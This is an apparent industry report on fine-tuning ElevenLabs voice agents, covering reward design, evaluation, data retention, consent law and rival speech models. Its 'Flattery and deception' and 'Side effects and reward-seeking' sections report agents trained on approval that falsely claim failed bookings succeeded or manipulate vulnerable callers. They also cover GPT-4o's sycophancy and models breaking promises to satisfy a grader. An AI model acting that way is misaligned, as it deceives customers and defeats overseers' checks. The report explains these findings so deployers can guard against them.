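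An agent that kept this manner but never broke policy would have a CSAT of at least 4.28. With *k* at 5, it would beat both agents in the table. Any call with a violation would score 0 or less, below even the worst-rated compliant call, so training would reduce violations while preserving the pleasant manner. With *k* at 0, the score would not penalize violations, so training might make the ones that please customers more common.

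### Flattery and deception

Experiments with simulated users suggest this danger is real. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, to win approval from users played by other language models. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give negative feedback when the agent admitted the error. After a few rounds, the agent learned to claim the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York.

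People who call a phone agent are in the same position, since they can't see whether a tool has worked. A reward that also included a database check would penalize the agent for falsely claiming to have made a booking. It might not penalize the agent for discouraging a trip, because there would be no booking and no claim about one.

The agent could also treat some users differently from others. In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made as few as 2% of users easy to influence and hinted at this in their background information. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users but gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. A check of average behaviour would probably have missed the difference. ElevenLabs' planned Memory feature would give agents background information about returning customers, so a company that combined it with training on CSAT should test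 the agent separately on vulnerable callers.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give false reassurance. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiments used an old, small model and simulated users, whose feedback the researchers consider realistic only for certain minorities of people. Rates of harmful behaviour may be very different in a real call centre, but customers there can also approve of false answers, which is what causes the behaviour.

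OpenAI encountered a milder version with real users. It released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began withdrawing the update three days later. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Weakening that reward is much like accidentally setting *k* too low.

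OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests found no serious problem, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users liked the new version in an A/B test, in which some people get the new model and others the old one. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. An A/B test that measures approval is poorly suited to detecting flattery, because flattery tends to raise approval. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

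An agent can face some of the same pressure without any training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a test in which a service agent's instructions define success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100, and its memory lists how often each past action succeeded. A customer then asks about the exchange policy. The agent might favour whichever action pleased earlier customers, even if this one only wants information.

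### Side effects and reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can also spread behaviour that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* measures how strongly a reply shows some trait, *T* is the average of *s* across all replies, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies each reply's probability. Cov, the covariance, is positive if replies with the trait gain probability faster than the others.

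For example, suppose an agent promises too much in 20% of its replies, and these are also its warmest replies. Customers reward the warmth. If a training step multiplies the probability of these replies by 1.5, their share rises from 20% to 30%, even though nobody rewarded the promises themselves. The covariance is (0.2 × 1.5) − 0.2 = 0.1, which equals the increase of 10 percentage points.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion weights. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems that included an answer suggested by another person, rewarded only correct answers, and measured how much wrong suggestions swayed it. The equation closely matched how this influence changed during training. A company could therefore track a few unwanted traits, such as overpromising or needless apologies, after every update and stop training if one becomes more common.

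Reward-seeking is an especially worrying trait. A reward-seeking model does what it expects the grader, the process that scores it, to reward, even if its developers or users want something else. During training, the grader usually rewards what they want, so the model looks well behaved. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from the developer's by training two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other these preferences are reversed.

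They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the late version was much more sensitive to what the grader rewarded.

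In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, after training had taught it to cheat on tests. The model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. If training rewards an agent for exploiting a loophole in a company's reliability check, the agent may therefore become more inclined to satisfy the grader at the expense of customers in other situations.

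*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The models, the amount of training, or the tasks might explain the different results.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help explain why reward-seeking grew in o3 but not in Olmo 3. An open-weight model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning may already be reward-seeking, so a business should test for this before and after training it further.

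### Testing before and after release

A business can still train on CSAT. It can combine CSAT with a large penalty for violations, as in the example of the two agents, and keep some measures out of the reward. If the same software scores the training calls and audits the finished agent, the audit will miss whatever the reward missed. The phone company might train on ratings and booking checks, then audit the new version for false statements, unjustified refunds and pressure on vulnerable callers.

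Rosu and Wang had to include harmless targets in training to keep their automated auditor from reporting faults that didn't exist. A company should similarly test its auditor on calls that people have already judged to be sound.

People should also review some of the calls. In 200 randomly chosen calls, a reviewer would expect to find 16 violations by agent A and 2 by agent B, a large enough difference to tell the agents apart. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), which describes a service model called OlaMind, lists reviews of about this size for dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool use. For invented facts, which may be rarer, experts labelled 5,000 items from live sessions. People continued to sample conversations every day after release.

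The new version should handle a small share of calls at first, while the old one handles the rest. The company has to compare them over the same weeks, since a storm that cuts off broadband would lower any agent's ratings. OpenAI says Intercom does this with general models for its Fin agent, comparing resolution rates and customer satisfaction in live A/B tests. The company also needs a way to restore the old version quickly. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing its instructions, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version for everyone.

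After its mistake, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even if the A/B test looked good. ElevenLabs' customers could adopt the same rule, but it would limit how often they could retrain their agents. If each update needs a week of callbacks, a human review and a small trial, the phone company could retrain its agent perhaps once a month, rather than after each conversation.

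### Results in working service agents

Fin is the best-known case of a service agent trained on a business outcome. VentureBeat reported that the company, then called Intercom, built its reinforcement learning around whether customers' problems were actually resolved. Intercom reported in *Announcing Fin Apex* that the resulting model soon handled almost all of Fin's English chat and email conversations. One gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75%, which Intercom calculates as a 22% drop in unresolved conversations. Fin reports that the next version, Apex 2.0, achieved 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first.

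Resolution is a better target than CSAT alone because it depends on whether the customer's problem was solved as well as on their mood. It can still mislead if the company counts cases where the customer gave up as resolved.

*CARE* (2026) gives more detail about an agent that handles food-delivery problems. The researchers ran each new version alongside the existing agent. The latest version scored higher on satisfaction for complaints about food quality (by 5.87 points) and late deliveries (4.33), and slightly higher for problems with handing over meals (0.97), the largest category. It scored lower for refunds (by 3.29 points) and order acceptance (1.78). Each category had few ratings, so these differences may be due to chance.

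The lower score for refunds could also mean that the new agent correctly refused more of them. Correct refusals and poor service can both lower satisfaction ratings, so the company would also need a policy check. Fully replacing the old agent would reduce the cost per service order by 70.5%, and replies were about 28% faster at every reported percentile. When the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning instead, the model collapsed during training.

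Other live tests can't isolate the effect of training. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* found gains in A/B tests across several kinds of request, especially those about identity and compliance. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports an A/B test of a whole system with its own documents, tools and trained model, any of which could account for the result.

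Better instructions and testing can improve an agent without training. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes five agents, for tasks such as deliveries, debt and card management, that raised customer satisfaction in live tests. The team improved the agents' prompts and the automated judges used to evaluate them, and left fine-tuning for future work. The agents were compared with an older support system, which may have been easy to beat. Before paying for reinforcement learning, the phone company should put similar effort into its current agent's instructions, then compare the trained agent with that improved version.

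## Access, price, data and consent

A business that still wants a tuned model after improving its agent's instructions cannot yet order one from ElevenLabs. Murphy offers the service to "businesses" without limiting it to any plan, country or company size. As of early December 2026, ElevenLabs had apparently not published a waiting list, eligibility rules, a minimum number of calls or a price, so interested companies can only ask the sales team.

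ElevenLabs' sales page for large customers, *Do more with voice across every part of your business*, doesn't mention fine-tuning. For its existing products, the company quotes each enterprise customer a price based on products, volume and infrastructure. It hasn't said whether it will price fine-tuning the same way. Murphy describes continuous optimization, which could mean paying for repeated training, so a buyer should ask for separate prices for the first round, each later round, and running the tuned model.

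ElevenLabs sells its existing fine-tuning products differently from the new service. Anyone on the Creator plan or above can order a Professional Voice Clone or a Music Finetune on the website without speaking to a researcher. Those products are trained on uploaded recordings, not live calls, so their access rules are a poor guide to what ElevenLabs will require for the new service.

Companies can try ElevenLabs in a pilot before signing an enterprise contract. Under the *Pilot Terms* (2025), a pilot is free and lasts 30 days unless the parties agree otherwise, and the customer may not use it in production or with the public. These terms predate the fine-tuning announcement and would suit fine-tuning badly, because a tuned agent needs a trial with real callers and 30 days leaves little time to count repeat calls.

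ElevenLabs may also launch the service as a beta, in which case separate beta rules would apply. For features that developers use through the API, those rules override ElevenLabs' *ElevenAPI Terms* (2026) wherever the two conflict.

### Which calls ElevenLabs keeps

Calls can be used for training only if they are stored. ElevenAgents records audio unless the business turns this off, according to ElevenLabs' *Audio saving*. It keeps conversations for two years by default, but businesses can choose any number of days, or no limit, separately for transcripts and audio, according to ElevenLabs' *Retention*. Enterprise customers can have ElevenLabs remove sensitive details before it stores a conversation. The strictest setting, Zero Retention Mode, stores no recordings or transcripts.

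| Setting in ElevenAgents | What ElevenLabs stores | What remains for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Transcripts and audio | Text and speech |
| Audio saving off | Transcripts | Text only |
| Redaction on | Transcripts with placeholders, audio with bleeps | Text and speech with gaps |
| Zero Retention Mode | No transcripts or audio | Only what the business stores itself |

Redaction makes audio less useful for training a speech-to-text model, because bleeps are likely to cover names, addresses and account numbers, the details that matter most for training. It is less harmful when training a language model, because engineers can fill the placeholders with invented details.

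### Whether one customer's calls can improve another's model

By default, ElevenLabs doesn't train on enterprise customers' data, except where necessary to provide those customers' services. It can use other customers' data to train its shared audio models until they turn off a setting called "Improve the models for everyone". Turning it off affects only new data.

Outside the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland, customers without a negotiated contract accept ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026). These terms give ElevenLabs a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use customers' content to improve its services and develop new ones. A small firm that launched an agent in January and opted out in June would stop further training, but it couldn't undo any use ElevenLabs had already made of those five months of calls.

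The exception for an enterprise customer's own services would plausibly cover training that customer's model, since that is the service it is buying. It shouldn't cover using the customer's calls to improve a competitor's agent. Staniszewski presented fine-tuning as a way to "extend your own unique advantage", and that advantage would shrink if other customers' models were trained on the same calls.

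Privacy terms protect only part of that advantage. ElevenLabs' *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) commits the company to handling customers' personal data on their instructions. Where US privacy laws apply, it also bars the company, with some exceptions, from combining one customer's personal data with data from other sources. But a bank's most valuable data may not be personal. If its calls show that customers take a loan refusal more calmly when the agent explains the reason first, ElevenLabs could learn this without keeping any names. The bank's contract should therefore cover transcripts, ratings and tuned weights, whether or not they contain personal data.

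The standard terms allow ElevenLabs to use "feedback" about its services for any purpose and to treat it as non-confidential. The contract should also make clear that the bank's corrections aren't feedback. If the bank's staff mark 5,000 replies as good or bad, those marks are training data that cost the bank money.

The companies that supply closed language models to ElevenAgents are a smaller worry. According to ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)*, its agreements forbid them to train on customers' content, whatever the customer's settings.

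### Zero Retention Mode

ElevenLabs offers Zero Retention Mode to selected enterprise customers, mainly in healthcare and banking. The mode deletes most request and response data as soon as the request is complete. ElevenAgents customers turn it on separately for each agent. ElevenLabs then has no conversations from that agent to train on, even though hospitals and banks have some of the best reasons to tune a model.

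The company's existing fine-tuning products have the same conflict. Voice cloning and Music Finetunes don't qualify for Zero Retention Mode because they can't work without stored data. For a Music Finetune, ElevenLabs keeps the training recordings for 30 days and also keeps the trained model. It hasn't announced a rule for the new service. Under any rule, someone will have to store the calls long enough to train on them and keep the tuned weights for as long as the agent uses them.

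One solution is for the business to keep its own copy. ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (per-agent)* explains that customers can still receive information about each call through a webhook, an automatic message to their own server when the call ends. If that information includes the transcript, the business could store it, replace the personal details and give ElevenLabs only the cleaned version for training. The agent could stay in Zero Retention Mode if ElevenLabs allowed the tuned model to run there. Having to repeat this work for every update would make frequent retraining harder.

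Alternatively, the business could run two versions of its agent and send callers who agree to storage to the one that keeps calls. If 20% of a bank's 15,000 monthly callers agreed, the bank would collect 3,000 calls a month. Those calls might not be typical, though, because people calling about a debt or suspected fraud may be more likely to refuse. The tuned model would then be trained on fewer of the hardest conversations.

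HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires healthcare providers to sign a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles patient data for them. According to its document *HIPAA*, ElevenLabs signs these agreements only with enterprise customers, and they cover an agent only while it is in Zero Retention Mode. A hospital that turns the mode off must not let the agent receive patient data. With the mode on, ElevenLabs can still report call lengths and success rates, so it might see that 12% of bookings failed but have no transcripts to explain why.

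A hospital could try to negotiate an exception, because ElevenLabs' developer terms allow patient data that the company has expressly agreed in writing to accept. The hospital could also tune an open-weight model elsewhere and connect it to its agent, after signing an agreement with the model's operator and notifying ElevenLabs' support team.

The hospital has few models to choose from on ElevenLabs' own servers. The only open-weight models ElevenLabs lists for Zero Retention Mode are GLM-5.2 and the larger Qwen. The list doesn't include the smaller Qwen, which suits phone calls better.

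### Ownership, export and replacement

Under ElevenLabs' standard terms, customers keep the rights to their inputs and to the speech or text the services produce, but the terms exclude models from that output. The terms don't settle who owns a voice clone, but they give ElevenLabs a perpetual licence to use it if the customer has any rights in it. No published clause specifically covers a language or speech model tuned on a company's calls.

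A customer that tunes Eleven v4 would probably get at most exclusive use of the tuned version, since ElevenLabs has no obvious reason to hand over weights that contain its main product. The customer has more room to negotiate with an open-weight model. The model developer's licence determines what others may do with altered copies, and within those limits ElevenLabs and the customer can agree that the customer owns the adapter. The customer should also ask for the training settings and the exact version of the base model that the adapter fits.

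A customer that exports a tuned language model can run it on its own server and connect it to ElevenAgents. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026) then classify it as a customer-provided model. The customer is responsible for the model's security, legality and output, and any promises ElevenLabs has made about speed and uptime don't cover it.

Under its data addendum, ElevenLabs must delete enterprise customers' content within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions for legal duties and backups. The addendum doesn't mention tuned weights. If the weights count as content, a customer that hasn't exported its model will lose it, but if they don't, ElevenLabs may be able to keep a model trained on the customer's calls. A contract could avoid both outcomes by requiring ElevenLabs to deliver the weights and then delete its copy.

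A customer can also lose its base model during the contract. ElevenLabs may withdraw a language model from ElevenAgents without breaching the contract, either to deal with a legal or regulatory risk or because the model's provider no longer offers it on the same terms. A company that pays for tuning should ask for a minimum period of service, several months' notice, and the price of training a replacement.

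The company will also need the training data. If ElevenLabs deleted it after 30 days, as it does for Music Finetunes, the company could retrain only from its own copy. However, privacy law discourages companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. A cleaned set of a few thousand calls is easier to justify keeping than the full archive.

### What callers have to know

ElevenLabs requires businesses to tell callers, before a conversation starts, that they are dealing with AI, that ElevenLabs and its suppliers process the conversation, and that the business is recording it, if it is. Where the law requires consent, the business must keep proof of it for at least five years. ElevenLabs keeps the conversation itself for two years by default. If a regulator fines ElevenLabs because of how a business used an agent, the business must reimburse ElevenLabs.

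A caller who agrees to be recorded has not necessarily agreed to let the recording train a model. US federal law generally allows recording a call if one party agrees, while California and several other states require everyone's agreement for confidential calls. Neither rule determines what the business may do with the recording later. Many companies announce that they record calls "for training and quality purposes", but most callers will assume this means training staff and may not expect an outside company to use their words to adjust a model.

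In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Even if a company lawfully recorded calls to settle disputes, it has to show that training a model on the recordings is compatible with that purpose, or get new consent.

The law in some places gives biometric data extra protection, which can apply to voices. Under the GDPR, a voice recording becomes biometric data only when someone processes it technically in a way that can identify the speaker. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint.

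Training Scribe to recognize words doesn't require identifying anyone. Tuning a speech model with a sample of each employee's voice, as in the bank example, comes closer to identifying people, because the model has to represent what makes each speaker distinctive. ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) says that the company's checks of whether a voice belongs to a user may involve data that some laws treat as biometric. The policy doesn't cover people who phone another company's agent. Those callers' data is governed by that company's contract with ElevenLabs, and callers have to take questions to the company they phoned.

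If a caller withdraws consent, the business can delete the recording but can't easily remove its influence from the model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that whether it is depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A business should therefore record which calls it used to train each version of its model, so that it can leave out the calls of anyone who has withdrawn consent when it next trains.

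### The EU's AI Act

Two duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, matter for a tuned agent. The first is to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market by then since 2 December. Eleven v4 came out in September, so it presumably did not qualify for the later date.

The duty to mark the audio falls on the provider of the system that generates it, which will usually be ElevenLabs. Fine-tuning should make no difference if separate software adds the mark after the model has produced the speech, but it might weaken a mark that the model itself produces. In that case, the customer should ask ElevenLabs to test the tuned version. An inaudible mark doesn't replace telling callers that they are talking to AI.

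The other set of duties applies to providers of general-purpose models, which include the larger language models behind agents. These providers must, for example, document how they trained the model and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't determine or estimate that figure, the threshold for models without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

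Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. Suppose the phone company tunes the smaller Qwen, which uses 3 billion weights per token, on 20,000 calls of 2,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That is 120 million tokens, so the computation is

6 × 3 billion × 120 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is about 15,000 times higher. Reinforcement learning needs more computation, but even 100 times as much would leave the company far below the threshold.

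### A European clinic

Suppose a private clinic in Dublin has an ElevenLabs agent that books appointments. The agent handles 2,000 calls a month, averaging four minutes each, and the clinic has 40,000 archived recordings. The clinic wants the agent to recognize its patients' medicines and stop booking the wrong type of appointment.

The clinic's archive of recorded calls is probably the wrong place to start. Someone who rings to book a scan reveals something about their health, and the GDPR bans the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. The exception for providing care probably covers the booking but is much less likely to cover training a model. If the clinic told patients only that it recorded calls to check appointment details, it would be safer to leave the archive alone and ask for explicit consent on new calls.

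The agent could ask for consent after it has made the booking, so that patients don't feel their appointment depends on the answer. If 30% agree, the clinic gains 600 calls a month, or 40 hours of audio. At that rate, it would take a little over three months to collect the 127 hours that Omi used to tune its medical transcription model. Correcting the transcripts would then take about 500 hours, at four hours for each hour of audio.

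ElevenLabs' privacy policy bars all users from uploading the voices of people under 18. The policy doesn't govern data that the company handles for business customers, so it is unclear whether the ban applies to the clinic's recordings. To be safe, the clinic should leave out every call in which a child speaks.

The clinic is outside HIPAA, but it still needs ElevenLabs to agree in writing to receive health data for training. The international transfers annex to ElevenLabs' data addendum lists sensitive data as "N/A", so the clinic should have it changed to name health data and the safeguards for them. The GDPR also normally requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of health data, and ElevenLabs commits in the addendum to reasonable help with one.

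Even if the clinic chose EU storage, the addendum allows ElevenLabs' suppliers, support staff and moderators outside the EU to process or see personal data. The clinic would have to list these cases in its assessment and could ask ElevenLabs to restrict access to the training calls.

If the clinic wants to keep its live agent in Zero Retention Mode, it may have trouble finding a base model. The larger Qwen works in that mode only for customers whose data ElevenLabs stores in the US. ElevenLabs lists GLM-5.2 without that restriction in its HIPAA documentation, but its Zero Retention Mode page lists only Qwen among the models ElevenLabs hosts. The clinic should get a written answer from ElevenLabs on whether GLM-5.2 works in that mode before it pays anyone to tune the model.

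ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) also requires organizations that perform public functions and are wholly or partly owned or controlled by a government to get written approval before using any of the company's services. A state-owned clinic would need this approval.

The clinic can avoid most of these problems by starting with acted calls instead of recordings of patients. Its receptionists know which medicines callers mispronounce and which appointments they confuse. If 20 employees each act out 15 calls with invented names and symptoms, the clinic will have 300 recordings that contain no patient data. The employees would still have to agree to the use of their voices. The acted calls won't capture everything real patients do, but they are enough to test whether ElevenLabs' medical transcription model, a list of local doctors' names and clearer booking instructions already fix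 most of the errors. If they do, the clinic doesn't need to train on patients' calls.

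## How rivals let customers adapt speech models

In late 2026, a business that already had consented recordings and corrected transcripts could use them without waiting for ElevenLabs. It could have Microsoft train a voice, or download a transcription model from the chip maker NVIDIA and train that on its own calls. Suppliers differ most in who does the training and who holds the weights afterwards.

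| Product | What it adapts | Weights change? | What the customer supplies | How to get it | Price | Can the customer take the model away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' planned service | Voice models, some open-weight language models | Yes | Data from live deployments | With ElevenLabs' researchers | Not announced | Not announced |
| Microsoft professional voice | Voice | Yes | 300 to 2,000 recorded lines | Self-service after approval | Up to $936 for training, then $4.04 an hour for hosting | Only to another Microsoft region |
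| Speechify fine-tuned cloning | Voice | Yes | Hours of audio | Through sales | By arrangement | Apparently not |
| Mistral Voxtral Transcribe 3 | Transcription | No | Terms or background text | Self-service | About $0.003 to $0.004 a minute | No download, but private deployment through sales |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | Transcription for healthcare | Not for each customer | Nothing | Self-service | By amount transcribed | No |
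| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 models | Transcription | Yes | Recordings with correct transcripts | The customer trains it or hires a host | Free download, hardware extra | Yes |

OpenAI, Cartesia and AssemblyAI also sell speech models, and a buyer should put the same questions to them.

### Voices

Microsoft's professional voice fine-tuning is the nearest equivalent to ElevenLabs' Professional Voice Cloning. Microsoft requires at least 300 recorded lines, or about 30 minutes of speech, and recommends 2,000 lines, or two to three hours, for a voice that will speak to customers. ElevenLabs asks for the same amounts. The French company Mistral has a similar minimum. *Voxtral 3*, the company's announcement of its October speech models, introduced Pro Voice, a service that copies a speaker's character and emotional range from 30 minutes of audio. That is far more audio than conditioning needs, so Pro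 Voice probably changes the model's weights.

Anyone on ElevenLabs' Creator plan can order a Professional clone, but Microsoft's customers have to apply first. Microsoft judges applications partly by how the customer intends to use the voice. Customers without approval can make a trial voice from 20 to 50 lines in less than an hour of computing, but they can't use it commercially.

With Microsoft, the bank in the earlier example could clone its actor's voice in its own account after registering the actor's spoken statement of consent, whereas ElevenLabs requires the actor to make the clone. A retired actor might agree to record a statement but not to manage an account. The bank might not be able to use all 45 minutes of its audio, though, because telephone menus repeat sentences and Microsoft's service flags duplicates.

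Hosting is the expensive part of a Microsoft voice. CostBench's *Microsoft Speech Services Pricing 2026* (2026) lists training at $52 per compute hour, capped at $936, and hosting at $4.04 an hour for each voice. Microsoft's *Train your professional voice model* gives an average of about 10 compute hours, which would cost $520. Another Microsoft page gives 20 to 40 hours, which would reach the $936 cap. Hosting costs more than the $416 difference within five days.

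Hosting a voice year-round costs about $35,400, before any charge for the speech it generates. That would be about $1.45 a call for the Dublin clinic, which has 2,000 calls a month, and 3 cents a call for a company with 100,000. ElevenLabs includes Professional clones in its subscriptions, so ElevenLabs is likely to be much cheaper for a small business.

Speechify, which sells text-to-speech, offers both conditioning and fine-tuning. Customers can clone a voice from a short sample without help, but they have to arrange the better version, *fine-tuned voice cloning*, through its sales team. For this version, Speechify asks for a record of the speaker's consent and hours of audio, so that the model can learn how the person speaks across many kinds of sentence. Customers then select the finished voice by an identifier on Speechify's normal service. They apparently don't receive the weights.

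Microsoft's customers can't take their trained voice model to another supplier either. They can copy it from one Microsoft region to another, which helps a company that needs to keep its processing in a particular country. A company that switches suppliers will need the original recordings and a contract with the actor that allows a second clone.

These services all copy one speaker, so they wouldn't help the bank make an actor's voice sound as patient as its best employees. Its engineers could instead train an open-weight text-to-speech model on many speakers, as researchers did with Chatterbox and Singapore English. The bank would then give up the quality of Eleven v4, and listeners might prefer a voice that sounds human, even if it sounds impatient.

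### Transcription models that stay with the supplier

Microsoft also sells custom speech, which adapts its transcription model to a customer's material. It is the closest existing product to a company-specific version of Scribe. Microsoft's *Enterprise-grade voice intelligence you can trust at global scale* lists separate charges for training and hosting, as it does for custom voices. Customers can use both kinds of custom model in Voice Live, Microsoft's service for spoken conversations, where the basic price depends on the language model they choose. Microsoft reserves the right to update or retire those language models, so its customers, like ElevenLabs' customers, risk losing a familiar model.

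*Amazon Transcribe Medical*, AWS's ready-made model for healthcare, covers primary care and seven specialties, including cardiology, neurology and oncology. It transcribes live speech and recordings, and hospitals pay only for what they transcribe. In Appen's test, it was the best model on medications but did poorly overall.

Amazon Transcribe Medical stores neither the audio nor the transcript. This suits a hospital that cannot let ElevenLabs keep its calls, but Amazon, like ElevenLabs in Zero Retention Mode, can't use those calls to improve the hospital's results. The hospital would have to collect the errors itself and correct them in software that runs after transcription.

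*Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, 2026) introduced Google's general transcription model in August. According to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Transcribe with smarter speech to text* (2026), the model supports more than 85 languages, and Google designed it to handle specialist vocabulary and several speakers. A general model with a wide vocabulary may make tuning unnecessary for some businesses. But it can't account for names that mean different things at different companies, such as "Breeze" for one phone company's cheapest package and another's router.

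Mistral lets developers supply such names without training by sending a list of terms with the recording, as with ElevenLabs' keyterm prompting. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* (2026) explains the mechanism in more detail than ElevenLabs does for Scribe. Part of the model is a language model that receives the recording, converted into lists of numbers, followed by a special marker and the customer's terms. It then writes the transcript one token at a time, so both the sound and the terms can influence every word.

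The customer can also send whole sentences. The phone company might add "The caller lives in Leith, a district of Edinburgh", which could help the model choose between "Leith" and "Keith" when both are on the list. Whether it works would depend on how much weight the model gives the sentence when the audio is unclear. The phone company could test this with a few dozen recordings of callers saying "Leith" or "Keith", half of them paired with misleading background text.

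Mistral says businesses can use specialist vocabulary this way "without the need for fine-tuning". That claim is too strong for businesses whose errors come from accents or noisy lines, since a model can't learn from text how callers sound.

A better underlying model can help more than either method. Mistral built a small and a very small version of Voxtral Transcribe 3 from different language models, and found that the version built from the larger model did better on the names of medicines, places and well-known people. Businesses often tune models to handle such names, so they should try a larger model before paying to train a smaller one, provided the extra size doesn't slow their agents too much.

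Mistral finished the training with direct preference optimization, which compares a better reply with a worse one, to fix particular faults. The same approach could work for a single company. When an employee corrects a transcript, the correction becomes the better version and the original the worse one. ElevenLabs could build such pairs from a customer's calls, although it hasn't said it will.

Mistral's customers can't adapt its new models themselves. The company released Voxtral 3 on 20 October without downloadable weights, according to Bartlett (2026) in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*. Earlier Voxtral models were open. For example, Mistral released Voxtral Realtime in February under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell the model, according to its *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026).

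Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) explains that companies can still arrange to run the model on their own servers through Mistral's sales team. This gives them control over where the audio goes, but not necessarily the right to alter the model. In July 2025, Mistral was offering large customers fine-tuning for their field, according to The Decoder. A company that wants this for Voxtral 3 should have its contract state whether fine-tuning is available and give it the right to keep the fine-tuned model.

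### Transcription models a business can train itself

NVIDIA gives customers much more control. It released Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe on 28 October 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, according to TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026). The model handles recordings of up to an hour in 40 languages and runs on a single data-centre GPU. It can't serve as the first stage of a phone agent because it doesn't process live speech, but it could transcribe calls afterwards, for example to prepare training data or check what an agent promised.

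*High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (2026) describes the transcription model's design. One network with 600 million weights converts speech into numbers that represent what people said, while a smaller one tracks who was speaking. A language model then writes the transcript, using 3.5 billion of its about 32 billion weights for each token. Because it is a language model, users can instruct it, for example, to write numbers as digits or to expect certain names.

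NVIDIA has published results for the model with and without fine-tuning. *Nvidia releases all-in-one adaptable Nemotron 3.5 audio transcription and translation model* (Dotson, 2026) gives a word error rate of 30.8% as released, 20.8% with careful prompting and 11.8% after fine-tuning. Dotson names the test only for the last figure, which comes from a set of Indian medical speech from the health company Eka Care. The other two figures are probably from the same test, because 30.8% would be extremely poor for ordinary speech, and NVIDIA reports an average of 4.62% on more general recordings in seven languages.

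If so, they compare fine-tuning with good prompting, which Omi's figures for Parakeet do not. Prompting removed about a third of the errors, and fine-tuning removed 43% of those that remained. A business that compared the tuned model with the unprompted original would credit fine-tuning with an improvement of 19 percentage points, although better instructions alone could have achieved 10 of them.

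Fine-tuning still produced a large improvement of nine percentage points. But the test was unusually hard for the original model, and NVIDIA benefits when more customers train on its chips. Even the tuned model got about one word in eight wrong. A clinic would want to know how many of those errors were in medicine names, and whether the same training helped with recordings from its own phones.

A company that holds a model's weights can also change parts of it that hosted services don't expose. For example, it can add a missing alphabet, which customers of Scribe or Gemini can't do, although they can send unfamiliar terms. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) fine-tuned a range of open-weight models, including seven versions of OpenAI's Whisper and two models from NVIDIA. It added 33 language markers to each Whisper model and 660 rows of weights for characters to NVIDIA's small streaming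 model.

The step size, η in the training formula, also varied across these experiments. The researchers used 0.0001 for the smallest Whisper model and 0.00001 for the largest ones and for Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe. In the streaming model, they used 0.001 for the new characters, ten times the step size for the rest of the model. Large steps could destroy useful knowledge in the existing weights, but the new weights contain no such knowledge yet. Using 0.001 for the whole model might teach it the new characters but ruin its English.

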